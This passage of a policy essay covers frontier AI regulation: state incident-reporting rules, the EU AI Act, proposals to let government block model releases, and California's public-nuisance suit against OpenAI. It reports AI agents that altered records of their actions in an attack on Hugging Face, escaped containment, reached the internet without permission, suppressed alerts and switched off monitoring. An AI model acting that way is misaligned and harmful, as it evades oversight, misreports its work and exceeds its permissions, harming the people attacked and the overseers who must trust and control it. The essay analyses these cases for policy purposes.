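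None of the three states requires companies to report most near misses. In California and Illinois, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts, because agents altered records of what they had done but nobody was hurt. A rule meant to warn the state about catastrophes should clearly cover that attack.

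The European Union's law is stricter as written. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It does not approve models in advance, so a release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes, and its orders do not stop a company from running the same model outside the EU. The code of practice explains how a company can comply. Most leading American developers have signed it, but Meta has refused. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

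In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that American states are regulating AI too early. He wants laws to expire unless legislators renew them, and he wants funding for evidence on whether they work. He also reports that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them. Expiry dates and better evidence seem worth having for almost any AI law. But Frazier would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", and a danger that could kill people everywhere might not be proven until the disaster happens.

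### Who could block a release in the United States?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei calls for a stronger law. He writes that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

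Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. He expects even stricter rules may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

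In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That standard is much harder to meet than the "unacceptable risks" of Amodei's essay. Almost anyone would find a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year unacceptable, but few judges would call the catastrophe imminent.

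The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz described it as stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" given how much state law it would override. Nathan Calvin said some of its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. There are good reasons to want one national standard instead of fifty, but Congress would be removing existing rules in exchange for a power the government could hardly ever use.

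By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the federal government can challenge the law in court or withhold some funding.

The federal government can already stop a release in an emergency, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's Fable 5. People who fear giving officials a power to block models should compare it with the emergency power officials already have. A law could specify what evidence the government needs, how quickly it must decide and where the company can appeal. It could also require testing before release, so that officials would be less likely to learn about a danger only after customers have the model.

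### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its way of developing models is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's rights or safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

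Public nuisance law fits this kind of danger because the state doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe or show that the damages would cover one. If Bonta wins, the judge could impose safeguards that no AI statute requires. American courts disagree about how broadly the law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for promoting it for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply public nuisance law to a company that sold opioid painkillers.

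The case may largely depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Bonta calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and says it was one of 80 known incidents, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment. Courts usually ask whether someone could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, which could weaken a defense that nobody had seen hundreds of agents attack an outside company before. OpenAI's staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in May, and a developer might well have expected such an agent to do damage there.

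OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This helps OpenAI if the issue is fairness, but it makes the harm look more foreseeable. It is also not a complete defence that competitors were equally careless. In 1932 Learned Hand ruled against the owner of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and the owner could say that most tugs had none either. Hand held that an entire industry might be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

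Fifteen states have also demanded answers from the company about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026, which concerns ChatGPT and not the attack, combines negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), so it may give courts an earlier chance to decide which of these legal theories apply to AI at all.

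The Californian case could also make AI companies less open. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports, including one from October that its agents had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. Other companies may conclude it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them. Legislators could protect AI companies that report near misses quickly and in full, much as American aviation protects pilots, while leaving the companies liable for any harm and for ignoring the problems they reported.
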